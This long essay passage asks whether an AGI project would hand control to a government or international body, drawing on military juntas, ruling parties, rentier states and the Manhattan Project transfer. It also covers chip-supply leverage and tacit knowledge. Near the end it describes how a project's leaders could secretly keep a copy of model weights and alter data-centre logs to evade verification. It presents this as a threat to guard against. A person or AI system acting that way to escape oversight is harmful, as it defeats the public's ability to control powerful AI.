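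A company could remove staff from its most important work simply to save money, even if its managers had no plan to seize power. *The main impact from automated AI production* points out that software experts cost far more than AI, and that people may slow down a process that AI could handle better alone. The company might still keep its staff, out of loyalty or so that people could oversee the AI, but it would have to accept the extra cost.

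AI had not replaced the most senior researchers by mid-2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models could match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but were much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. If this company's account of its own product is accurate, the people who run experiments are losing leverage first, while those who decide what to study still have some. Progress since then may have narrowed the gap. In *AI #194*, thezvi describes how many people shortened their forecasts after the testing organisation METR reported on the acceleration of AI research in late 2026, and argues that they changed their minds too much.

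So most companies are probably still below the threshold if a large part of their staff might leave together, but they may already be above it if only a few junior people would go. A company could also pass it without its leaders noticing, since nobody learns exactly how much the staff were needed until they have gone.

### What a quarrel would lead to instead

When factions of an army fight each other, they damage the army that both sides want to keep. A fight over an AGI project need not damage the system, because the model weights would be the same afterwards. Whichever faction ended up with the weights and the computers could keep using the system, so a faction that expects to win has less reason to compromise than officers have.

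Past quarrels at AI companies have often ended with people leaving to start rivals. Several OpenAI employees, including Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, who had been on the board that dismissed Altman, later left to co-found Safe Superintelligence. If companies like these caught up with the original project, they would end its monopoly on AGI. But if the project was already far ahead, its leaders could let the dissenters go and keep its lead.

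A losing faction could also go to the government. Its members might rather see an elected government control the AGI than leave it with colleagues they no longer trusted. They could tell officials what the project had built, where it kept the weights and how to secure them. This seems the most likely way for a split to cause a handover, but it would work only while the government was still strong enough to take control.

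## Whether the rulers need an economy they cannot run alone

Officers often quarrel more when the economy worsens. A junta becomes responsible for growth, prices and debt, which few officers know how to manage. It may hire civilian economists to make policy, but it still needs banks to lend, firms to invest and people to pay taxes. In a crisis, lenders and investors pull out, the economists' programme loses credibility, and the public blames the army. Officers then disagree about what to cut and whom to rescue, and some decide that governing harms the army more than leaving office would.

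Geddes argues that this makes military governments more vulnerable to downturns than other dictatorships, because bad economic news can cause or deepen the splits that lead officers to give up power. A strongman's circle can put up with poor growth, and its loyalty is in doubt only when the economy gets so bad that the government can't pay its soldiers and officials.

### How closely exits follow downturns

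Nearly all specialists believe that poor economic performance makes a dictatorship more likely to break down, and Geddes reports that most quantitative studies support them. In one of these studies, Przeworski and Limongi tested growth over several periods and found that only growth in the year before a transition had an effect. Haggard and Kaufman also connect economic crises to the withdrawal of authoritarian rulers in *The Political Economy of Democratic Transitions*, a 1995 book on twelve Latin American and Asian countries.

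The table gives figures from Geddes's own data. The last two columns show the share of regimes that ended within a five-year period.

| Type of regime | Average change in income per head in the year before the fall | Ended, average five-year period, 1945–94 | Ended, 1980–84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | +0.4% | 35% | 55% |
| Personalist | −0.5% | 20% | 14% |
| Single-party | about −4% | 8% | 12% |

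On average, military regimes fell after a year of weak growth, well short of a slump. Geddes thinks officers tend to step down before conditions become desperate. But the averages include only regimes that fell, so they would look much the same if officers had left for reasons unrelated to the economy.

The failure rates are better evidence. In the early 1980s, when a debt crisis hit much of the developing world, more than half of the military regimes ended, while other types of regime survived at about their usual rate. But there were only 11 military regimes in that sample, so if one or two more had survived, the failure rate would have been close to the 40% of the late 1970s.

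The results of the statistical studies also depend on which events count as transitions. Haggard and Kaufman (2016), in *Democratization During the Third Wave*, compared two widely used datasets and found that only 55.4% of the transitions in one also appeared in the other, even allowing the dates to differ by up to two years. They warn that small differences in coding can change the estimated effect of a short shock. If only the preceding year's growth matters, a transition dated one year too late could hide the effect or create a false one. The studies are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

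A weak economy can also bring officers back. Officers who give up power during an economic crisis leave their successors to deal with it, and Haggard and Kaufman describe research by Svolik, who found that poor economic performance drives the collapse of democracies that are not yet secure.

### Uruguay's debt crisis

Uruguay's officers took power in 1973, after a decade and a half of economic stagnation. They soon crushed the urban guerrillas, and then justified their harsh rule mainly by economic performance, according to a history published by the US Library of Congress. They relied on civilian experts, above all the Harvard-trained economist Alejandro Végh Villegas, who lifted many restrictions on banks and opened the country to foreign trade and investment. Some officers resisted his plans to dismiss public employees and sell state companies.

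The programme worked for several years. The Library of Congress's *Restructuring under the Military Regime, 1973-85* reports that the economy grew by 3.9% a year between 1974 and 1978. To slow inflation, the government then began announcing small devaluations of the peso months in advance. Prices rose faster than the peso fell, which made Uruguayan goods expensive abroad. Official policy also encouraged farmers and manufacturers to borrow in dollars.

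In November 1982 Uruguay's government gave up the scheduled devaluations and the peso collapsed. Anyone who earned pesos and owed dollars had a much larger debt, and thousands of people and businesses went bankrupt. To save private banks, the state bought their bad loans, which increased its own deficit and foreign debt. Oddone and Marandino's *The History of Uruguay* explains that the devaluation also damaged public finances directly, because much of the government's debt was in dollars. It dates the banking crisis and the default to 1983.

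Output fell by 9.4% in 1982, and the public deficit reached 18.4% of GDP. By 1984 the foreign debt was about $3 billion, seven times its level in 1973. The Library of Congress gives two sets of figures for the wider damage. In one, GDP fell by a sixth between 1982 and 1984, and unemployment was 13%. In the other, GDP fell by about 20% between 1981 and 1983, and unemployment was 17%.

The officers were losing political control at the same time. The Library of Congress' *The Opposition and the Reemergence of Parties, 1980-84* describes how opponents of the regime won the 1982 elections for party leaders, and in November 1983 every opposition party joined a rally for free elections. Strikes followed in 1984. The Library of Congress' *The Transition to Democracy, 1984-85* describes the Naval Club Pact, which the armed forces then signed with three parties, agreeing to a national election in November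 1984. The officers had planned a civilian government under military supervision, and their economic failure was one reason they had to accept less.

The exit began before the debt crisis, however. Rial (1990) places the turning point in 1980, when voters rejected the military's proposed constitution in a plebiscite. The economy had grown by 6.2% the year before. The crisis seems to have weakened the officers' bargaining position after they had lost the argument about their right to rule.

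They also had little economic power to give up. According to a CIA assessment written before the 1984 elections, civilian experts already made the key economic decisions, and a transfer of power to civilians acceptable to the military would probably not change economic policy much.

### When rulers have an income of their own

Uruguay's officers depended on lenders, exporters and taxpayers whom they could not replace. Rulers with a large oilfield depend less on such people, because they can sell the oil abroad and pay their soldiers even if much of the population produces very little. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue this way and hardly taxes its citizens. Jensen and Wantchekon found that African countries rich in natural resources were less likely to become democracies, or to remain democratic if they did.

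*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) uses a formal model to explain why resource wealth makes coups against new democracies more likely. In the model, a new democracy inherits a strong army and will cut it back at the first opportunity. The soldiers know this, so they don't believe promises of future pay, and the government can deter a coup only with what it pays them now. Resource income makes coups harder to deter because soldiers who seized power could divide among themselves the money a democracy would spend on public goods.

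The government can afford to prevent a coup only if

γ ≤ [(1 − β) / β] × [w / (w − a)]

Here *γ* is the chance that a coup would succeed, and *β* is the weight soldiers give to the next period compared with the present one. A soldier receives *w* in each period under a military dictatorship and would receive *a* as an ordinary citizen of a secure democracy.

If β is 0.8, w is 10 and a is 5, the government can buy off the army as long as a coup has no more than a 50% chance of success. If the country then receives resource income of 1 per person, each citizen of a democracy gains 1, which raises a to 6. If one person in ten is a soldier, each soldier would gain 10 after a coup, which raises w to 20. The 50% limit falls to about 36%, so the government can no longer prevent a coup with a 40% chance of success. These numbers are invented, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that more resource income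 always lowers the limit.

They also find that resource wealth has an ambiguous effect on civilian elites who rule with the army's support. It gives the elite more to defend and more money to pay soldiers, but it also tempts the soldiers to take over. So the model's result is clear on whether soldiers will return to power, but less clear on whether rulers will give up power in the first place.

An AGI project's income could be far larger than an oilfield's, and fewer people would share it. If the project kept a working copy of its AGI after a handover, its members might have so much to gain from retaking power that no government could pay them enough not to try. If it kept no copy, γ might be close to zero and the government would have little reason to pay them. Under the model, the new holder of the AGI therefore has a strong reason to insist that the project keep nothing.

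Departing rulers often want to keep an income. Fearon and Francois (2021) argue that the prospect of international benefits makes autocrats more likely to start a transition themselves, and that autocrats who start one keep control of income that the opposition cannot take by changing the law. Officers might keep a business, for example. An AGI project that handed over its system would give up the source of its income, unless the new holder agreed to share the profits.

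### The "intelligence curse"

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the comparison with oil to AI. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and because they can threaten those in power. Employers pay high salaries to engineers they can't replace, and governments build schools partly because educated citizens produce more tax revenue. If AI did the work more cheaply, these investments would no longer pay, and most people would lose the income that lets them make demands.

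A depression in the rest of the economy would then no longer give an AGI project a reason to negotiate. Mass unemployment can bring down a junta, but it might result from the project's success, and the project could keep earning money throughout. People would also blame a company less than a junta, because they don't expect a company to provide jobs for a whole country.

A change in the sources of government revenue would be one sign that this was happening. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a shift from the average OECD pattern towards that of the oil producers as evidence that the curse had begun. A government that drew most of its revenue from one AGI company might also be reluctant to force a handover, though it would have a strong motive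 to take the company over itself.

The effects of oil wealth vary. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine use, think autocrats share more of their oil wealth when they fear a revolt. Norway shared its oil wealth because it was already a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found the oil.

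Drago and Laine expect the fear of revolt to restrain rulers less when they have AI surveillance and autonomous drones. They conclude that democracy probably has to be in place first. That conclusion is less discouraging for a government's project in a working democracy than for one under a leader who has already escaped control.

The comparison with oil holds best for ownership. Both oil and AGI take a lot of capital to develop, and both can bring a few owners a large income without much help from the population. In some ways AGI would make its owners even less dependent on other people. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries because its oil will run out, and it needs people to extract the oil and ship it to foreign buyers. AI does not run out, and with good enough robots it could eventually maintain itself.

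In other ways, an AGI project would be less secure than an oil state. Nobody can copy an oilfield, but a rival company can train a similar model and sell its services for less. The project would have an oil state's income only while it kept a large lead. Its computers would also need constant electricity and replacement chips every few years.

The project would need customers too, and people without wages can't buy much. *The Intelligence Curse* answers that companies, governments and wealthy individuals could trade land, energy, computers and robots among themselves, for purposes such as national defence and settling Mars. Such an economy is possible in principle, but only if machines can do almost all physical work. Until then, the project would sell mostly to firms whose own customers live on wages.

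### What a project still has to buy

Today's AI developers still depend heavily on the wider economy. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) projects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Few organisations could raise that much without outside investors, who want some prospect of paying customers.

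Developers also need electricity and land for data centres, and both are already bottlenecks. Forethought suggests that a government could help by commissioning power plants, waiving environmental rules or redirecting energy supplies. A government could use the same powers to hold a project back. Cutting off the electricity would be the quickest form of economic pressure because it would stop a data centre at once, but only the host country could easily do it.

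The chip supply chain gives influence to more countries. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips that the American company Nvidia designs. Forethought also counts Japan, South Korea and Germany among the essential suppliers. Neither the US government nor any AI company controls this chain.

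A government's or company's dependence on other people leads to a handover only if those people want one. Investors would usually lose money if a company gave its AGI away, so they are more likely to oppose a handover than to demand it. A company that ran out of money before building AGI might sell itself to a larger firm or ask the government for help, but it would have no AGI to hand over. In Uruguay, by contrast, the crisis came while the officers still held the government their opponents wanted.

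Foreign governments have better reasons to press for shared control, since they could lose all their influence if another country built AGI alone. Forethought lists threats that they could make to bring the United States into an international project:

- They could refuse to supply chips, lithography machines or other equipment for making chips, or supply China instead.
- They could forbid their citizens to work on AI projects based in the United States.
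- They could close their markets to American AI and products related to it.
- Some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war.
- They could start a rival project, then threaten to cut corners on safety or sell its model weights to China.
- They could buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only in a shared project.

They could also offer money, skilled people and a guaranteed supply of chips. Forethought recommends that they form a coalition before negotiating, because they would have more bargaining power together.

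Forethought accepts that many of these threats look very unlikely at present, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. It adds that the threats might not need to be especially credible, because the United States would give up little under the proposed project, keeping 52% of the votes. It would give up much more in a full handover, so countries that wanted one would have to convince it that they would accept heavy losses of their own, including their chip companies' sales.

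### How long the suppliers' leverage lasts

A project under a chip embargo could keep running its AGI on the chips it already had and use the AGI to build its own chip supply, unless its partners had secured shared off-switches for its data centres in advance. Suppliers could force the project to settle only if its existing chips would wear out before it could make new ones.

If an AGI project's chips would last four years and it needed three to build its own supply, an embargo would slow its growth but not shut it down. If it needed six years, it would face two years without enough computers and would have good reason to negotiate. The project could improve its position by stockpiling chips before a dispute. It might also ask its government to seize factories or buy equipment on its behalf.

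AGI would shorten the wait, but nobody knows by how much. It could do the work inside a chip factory, but the factory, its machines and the power plants to run them would still take time to build, and the materials might come from countries that had joined the embargo. The period of dependence could be short if robots quickly became good at construction, but if physical work remained slow, foreign suppliers might keep their leverage for years after the project had AGI.

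Suppliers would therefore do best to use their leverage early, ideally before the project has AGI or a large stock of chips. But early action would also be the hardest to justify at home, because many people would still doubt that AGI was coming. Forethought thinks American leaders will more likely than not see AI as closer to electricity or the internet than to the start of an intelligence explosion. If leaders in the supplier countries see it the same way, they may keep selling chips until the project no longer needs them.

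## Whether there is an institution to return to

Creditors and suppliers can penalize rulers for staying in office. Officers also lose unusually little by leaving. A colonel who gives up a ministry is still a colonel, with a salary, a command and some prospect of promotion. His comrades return to the barracks with him, and he still has a respected public task because the country needs an army whoever governs it.

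### What officers go back to

Eric Nordlinger, in a 1977 book that Geddes quotes, found that many officers took over governments with little enthusiasm. He thought most of them would much rather have stayed in the barracks if they could have protected the army's interests from there.

Those interests are often ordinary. Geddes and colleagues list higher pay, better living conditions, faster promotion and the removal of rival forces such as party militias. Scholars have even cited the nicer uniforms of the presidential guard as a reason for coups. A civilian government can satisfy most of these demands, so officers do not need to hold office to get what they want.

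Geddes reports that all but the most senior members of a military regime can usually return to the barracks with their careers intact. Nervous new governments often raise military pay and budgets too. They are probably nervous because the army still has its weapons and could stage another coup. Officers therefore return to an institution that can defend its own budget.

Huntington (1991) writes in *How Countries Democratize* that military rulers hardly ever presented themselves as permanent. They promised to resume their normal duties once they had corrected the problems that had led them to take power. He lists 16 military regimes that moved towards democracy between 1974 and 1990. In 13, the rulers led the change or negotiated it with the opposition. In the other three (Argentina, Greece and Panama), the regime collapsed after a military defeat. The decision to leave almost always came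 after at least one change of leader, so the officers who arranged an exit were often not the ones who had seized power. He adds that officers who can easily return to the barracks may also find it easy to return to power.

Military incumbents stood in only 19% of transitional elections, while dominant-party and personalist incumbents stood in about four-fifths. This may be partly because officers have a career to resume. They may also expect to lose, or the opposition may insist that they stay out as part of the deal.

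A strongman who has made enemies in the army, for example by purging or murdering fellow officers, can hardly return to it as a colleague. Similarly, a fallback that suits an AGI project's staff may be worthless to its leader.

### Why ruling parties stay

Party officials have less to go back to, because a ruling party's main work is holding office. Geddes assumes that these officials want office for the sake of policy, influence or illicit income. She models the party as a leader's faction and a smaller rival faction, each of which can be in or out of office. Each cell lists the rival faction's payoff first and that of the leader's faction second.

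| | Leader's faction in office | Leader's faction out of office |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival faction in office** | 8, 10 | 5, 1 |
| **Rival faction out of office** | 3, 9 | 0, 0 |

In the top right cell the party has lost power, but members of the rival faction hold office in opposition. In the bottom left cell the party still rules, but without the rival faction. The rival faction gets 3 there because it likes the party's policies and can use its connections.

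Each faction does best by staying in office, whatever the other does. If the leader's faction stays, the rival faction gets a payoff of 8 by staying and 3 by leaving. If the leader's faction leaves, the rival faction gets 5 by staying and 0 by leaving. The leader's faction gets 10 by staying and 1 by leaving if the rival faction stays, and 9 by staying and 0 by leaving if the rival faction leaves. So neither faction leaves, and a quarrel between them does not normally end the regime.

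In the game between officers, a joint return to the barracks was stable because the factions got 5 and 4 from it. The two party factions get nothing from a joint exit. To make it stable, someone would have to offer them a fallback worth more than 5 to the rival faction and more than 9 to the leader's faction, which is what each could get by staying after the other left. Geddes doesn't make this calculation herself, and her numbers only rank the outcomes. But it implies that the leaders would need an alternative they liked better than ruling without their rivals.

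Ruling parties have survived crises that brought down military regimes. All 14 military regimes in power just before the oil shock of the late 1970s had fallen by 1988, but 85% of single-party regimes that did not depend on a foreign army were still in power a decade after the shock. Parties' lack of an institution to return to explains only part of this, since they also hand out jobs and education, and can win over critics by letting them compete for some seats.

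Geddes notes that former ruling parties stayed important wherever countries fully democratized, while several countries that did not democratize outlawed them. A party that is bound to lose power therefore has good reason to negotiate a democratic exit. In Huntington's list, nine of the 11 one-party regimes led or negotiated the transition, although three of the nine had only loosened their rule by 1990. So having no barracks to return to may affect how long rulers hold on to power more than how they behave once they can no longer keep it.

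### Which comparison fits an AGI project

An AGI project's leaders look more like a ruling party than an army in this respect. An army can do its main work without governing, but the project's main work is building and running AGI, and a handover would end its sole control of that. The project might be worse off than a party, which can hope to win back office at the next election.

The comparison fits an AGI project's staff less well. Most AI researchers presumably took their jobs to do research, and they may be as unenthusiastic about ruling as Nordlinger's officers were, but they would not necessarily be the ones who decide whether to hand over power.

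If the leaders do resemble a ruling party, the record of ruling parties is a better starting point than the record of juntas. The project would probably hold on to power through a crisis and offer concessions that left it in control. Geddes describes ruling parties that, under pressure from foreign donors and domestic opponents, let the opposition take part in politics but kept the government and its resources. An AGI project might similarly give outsiders a share of the profits or seats on a committee but keep the model weights.

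Some departing parties have tried to create a fallback by taking property with them. After decades of one-party rule, it was often unclear whether buildings and money belonged to the party or the state. Huntington cites reports that Nicaragua's Sandinista government transferred public property to its supporters after it lost the 1990 election. An AGI project's members could do much the same by secretly keeping a copy of the weights, so the handover would not be real.

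### How the US Army gave up the atomic bomb

One American project did hand over a powerful new technology while no other country had it. In October 1941, President Roosevelt assigned the War Department to build an atomic bomb, according to *Presidential Executive Order 9816*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The army ran the work through the Manhattan Engineer District. After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which required the army to transfer the programme to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission.

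The army seemed keen to finish the transfer. In its first report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) describes a meeting in October 1946 between its five new members and the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson. He agreed to keep the programme running until they were ready, but urged them to take it over and release military personnel as soon as possible. The commissioners spent two weeks touring the main sites and settled the details in December. They took control at midnight on 31 December 1946.

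President Truman's *Executive Order 9816* (Office of the Federal Register, 1946) transferred all fissionable material, atomic weapons, production plants, patents and technical information to the Atomic Energy Commission, along with everything else the Manhattan District owned. The Secretary of War could ask in writing to keep particular items, and if the Commission refused, the President would decide.

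Under the order, civilian employees moved to the Commission with the programme unless both sides agreed to exclude them. The army and navy only lent their personnel, "without prejudice to the military or naval status" of those people. An officer could therefore work for the Commission and then return to the army with his rank and career unharmed.

Most of the workforce did not change employer. The Manhattan District employed more than 5,000 people directly, but its contractors employed over 50,000 and went on running the sites. General Electric still ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California still ran Los Alamos, which had already lost many of its scientists. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer, became the Atomic Energy Commission's acting deputy general manager. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the programme during the war, agreed to act as a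 consultant.

The army had much less to lose than an AGI project would. It was far older than the bomb, and it still had soldiers to train, bases to run and occupied countries to administer. It also kept control of essentially military operations, and the Commission went on producing weapons for the country's defence, so the army still had the bomb's protection after giving up the programme. A company that earned most of its income from AGI would be handing over most of its business.

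The army also could not have lawfully refused the transfer, because Congress had ordered it and the President who appointed the commissioners also commanded the army. A year later Truman (1947), in *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, closed another wartime research agency by a similar order. A government's AGI project would be in much the same position as long as its officials still obeyed the law, but we could learn little from the precedent if they had stopped.

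The Manhattan District had no separate institution to return to, but its officers could return to the army because the district belonged to it. This suggests that whether an AGI project's staff have an institution to return to may also depend on the larger organisation around the project.

### Where an AGI project's members could go

The managers of a large company could have something like a barracks to return to. Google had a search and advertising business long before it had a leading AI model, and its managers could go back to running that business after a handover. But the new holder of the AGI could use it to offer the same services more cheaply. Managers of a company that had only developed AI would have even less to return to.

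Under Forethought's plan for an international project, the member countries would contract one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI. When the contract ended, a developer could go back to its other customers but not to building the most advanced models, because the members would ban frontier training runs outside the project.

The plan would require members to replace the founding treaty within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. This is a little like a junta's promise that its rule is temporary, though a written deadline is harder to ignore. But the new treaty could keep the same contractors, so the deadline alone would not make anybody leave.

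A laboratory could instead become a research institute or a safety inspector, testing AI systems and checking data centres on the new holder's behalf. Inspection seems the closest match to an army's public task, since it would be needed whoever held the AGI, and the laboratory's staff already have many of the skills. But an army can protect its budget because governments fear it, and an inspectorate would lack that protection. Its staff would rely on the new holder for money and access to the systems, and might doubt that either would last.

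Individual researchers could also go to universities, where many of the bomb's scientists could return to ordinary work. Of the nine people Truman appointed to advise the Commission on science, seven held university posts, among them Enrico Fermi at Chicago and Isidor Rabi at Columbia. These seven could continue their academic careers and still influence the programme.

Universities would be a weaker fallback for an AGI project's staff as a group than the barracks are for officers, who return with their unit and hierarchy intact. Researchers would scatter across many departments. The public might prefer this, because it would make it harder for them to regain power together. But universities would also need to have work for them. Physics departments still needed physicists after the bomb, while it is less obvious that computer science departments would need AI researchers after AGI.

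### What work would be left for AI researchers

AGI could by definition do research and safety testing more cheaply than the best specialists, so an institute or inspectorate would have little economic reason to employ those specialists. Officers who leave government do not have this problem, because their time in office has not made soldiers unnecessary.

Some jobs might survive because people want a human to do them. Citizens may insist on human inspectors they can question and dismiss, even if an AI system would find more faults. Governments will have to decide what to use AGI for, and the people who built it could advise them. Other researchers may keep studying AI out of curiosity, as people still play chess although computers play it better. Nobody knows whether such work would occupy thousands of researchers or a few dozen.

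Researchers would lose their old work even if the project kept its AGI, because the AI would do the research either way. By staying, they could gain access to the system, some influence over its use and perhaps a share of the income, but they might lose those too once the project's leaders no longer needed them. A researcher who expected dismissal could be better off with a handover, particularly if the new holder guaranteed her a post. The same post would be worth much less to the leaders, who would be giving up control they could otherwise keep.

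Staff who want a handover therefore have reason to press for one early. Once AI does the research, they will have the least to lose from a handover, but threatening to resign will have little effect.

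## Whether the capability can be handed over without its makers

An army passes to a new government largely intact. When a civilian takes over the defence ministry, the soldiers stay in their units, the weapons stay in the armouries and the sergeants keep training recruits. The minister does not need to know how to run an artillery regiment, because the people who know are still in their posts.

The new holder of an AGI might receive something less complete. The capability has four parts:

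- the model weights;
- the computers that run them;
- the training methods and data, which the holder needs to fix faults or build a successor;
- the skill of the staff, much of it tacit knowledge, which people have from practice and cannot fully write down.

The recipient would want to know whether it could use each part without the makers, and whether the makers could prove they had kept nothing. The table gives likely answers, inferred from what each part is like, for a project whose AI still needs human researchers.

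| Part | Usable without the makers? | Can the makers prove they kept none? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, with enough computers | No |
| Computers | Yes, with ordinary data-centre staff | Mostly, because large sites are hard to hide |
| Training methods and data | Partly, since written records leave things out | No |
| Staff skill | No, unless the staff come too | No, because people remember what they know |

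### What weapons designers could not write down

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case of a capability that depends on its makers. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that written information is not enough to design one. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports that they define explicit knowledge as anything that people can put into words or symbols and so copy in documents or computer files. Such copies can't fully convey tacit knowledge, so a newcomer usually has to work beside someone who already has it.

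They draw on the history of weapons programmes and on designers' recollections. In an article for The Independent, they describe how the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

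Soviet spies obtained much of what the Americans had written down. *Notes on Dark Sun*, which quotes from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, includes a Soviet physicist's account of finding about 10,000 pages of reports in the security service's safes after the war. The Soviet Union still did not test a bomb until August 1949, four years after the United States. The delay fits the argument about tacit knowledge, but the Soviet programme was also short of uranium, so the delay is a poor measure of how much skill it lacked.

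An American experiment in the 1960s points the other way. The Livermore laboratory wanted to know whether a small country could design a bomb from public information, and gave the task to three young physicists. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that they were chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They produced a credible design but never had to build it, and the engineering that surprised the physicists at Los Alamos came mostly during building. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists many other things a country would need, including processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and somewhere to test.

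MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense. A country that wanted them again would have to rediscover part of the skill.

### What happened when the bomb's makers left

The United States came close to losing some of that skill soon after the war. Los Alamos lost more than half its staff within about a year, as scientists returned to universities and soldiers left the army. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over the programme, it found a much smaller stockpile than it had expected. In April 1947 its chairman, David Lilienthal, told President Truman that the country had very few bombs, none of them assembled.

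The bombs of that time were stored as parts, and assembling one took dozens of trained people about two days. Most of the wartime assembly crews had gone home, and the army had not finished training replacements. The capability had also weakened because the plutonium reactors at Hanford were wearing out, and the army had shut one down to preserve it.

The damage did not last, because enough experienced people stayed at Los Alamos, or came back as consultants, for the laboratory to test improved designs in the spring of 1948. That recovery depended on the original makers being willing to help. A government that took an AGI from a hostile project might not get that help, and a company's engineers would be harder to command than soldiers.

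In one respect, the comparison overstates how much the recipient of an AGI would need its makers. The Commission had to assemble each bomb and manufacture more, while the recipient would get a finished system that it could run as often as its computers allowed. The recipient would need the makers mainly when the system failed in a way nobody else understood, or when it wanted a better system.

### How much of the skill the AI has

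An AGI, unlike a bomb, could do its makers' research, so much of their skill would pass to the new holder along with the weights. How close present systems are to this depends partly on how much AI research they already do.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, an estimate published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, rates the company's research tasks on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it does most of the task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic describes the AI as "leading" the work.

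Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, but none of the areas the company measured had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes AL5 as the level at which an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

Anthropic measured itself, using internal records such as Slack messages and ratings from its own models. Distinguishing collaborating from leading also takes some judgement. A supervisor who corrects the AI twice in an afternoon could reasonably classify the work as either.

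METR's researchers later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed most of this acceleration to the company's use of AI. Staff said AI contributed mainly by helping researchers and less through fully autonomous work.

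The same investigation shows why staff estimates should be treated with caution. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, yet progress had only doubled. Some of the gap may be real, since faster work on one task can leave people waiting for another, but people also judge their own productivity badly. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

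Other work by METR suggests that outsiders may not know when AI no longer needs its makers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

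For now, the new holder of a leading AI system would still need skilled people to improve it and check its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June. A new holder without the system's makers would have even fewer people who could tell good code from bad.

This may change soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that builds its own successor less than a year away. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times about particular bottlenecks as it learned more. Naive extrapolation is also risky because the last steps to full automation may include the choices that people find hardest to explain or delegate.

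Anthropic's treatment of METR's report is some evidence about tacit knowledge. The company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended this partly by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, some of the most valuable know-how can be written down. A project could then hand over a good deal of it on paper, or withhold it just as easily.

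### Easier to transfer, easier to keep

A capability that depends on people is hard to transfer, but it is also hard for a few leaders to keep for themselves. If an AGI project still needed 500 researchers and they all went to work for the new holder, the former chief executive could keep a copy of the weights but would struggle to improve it. The copy would gradually fall behind the official system.

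Once the AI can do the researchers' work, the new holder no longer needs their cooperation. A government could seize the weights and computers and run the project itself. But the former chief executive would not need the researchers either, so with a secret copy of the weights and enough computers, he could continue the research alone and perhaps catch up with the new holder.

This raises the project's coup value, which is what a departed ruler could expect to gain by trying to retake power, after allowing for the likely losses and the risk of failure. A retired general has no copy of the army, so he has to persuade serving officers to join him, and any of them might report the plot. A former project leader with a copy of a capable AI might not need to persuade anyone.

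A government deciding how early to demand a handover must choose between two risks. An early handover depends on the makers' goodwill, as the handover to the Atomic Energy Commission did, but leaves them less to keep. A later one can go ahead against their wishes, but gives the government less reason to believe it has received the only copy.

### Why a copy leaves no gap

Inspectors can often tell when nuclear material is missing. They estimate how much a reactor or enrichment plant has produced from its records, then compare this with the amount in store. If 10 kilograms have gone elsewhere, the store should be 10 kilograms short, give or take measurement error.

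Weights are different because copying them leaves the original unchanged. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The data centre's logs might record the transfer, but the project would control the logs, and a determined leader could have them altered.

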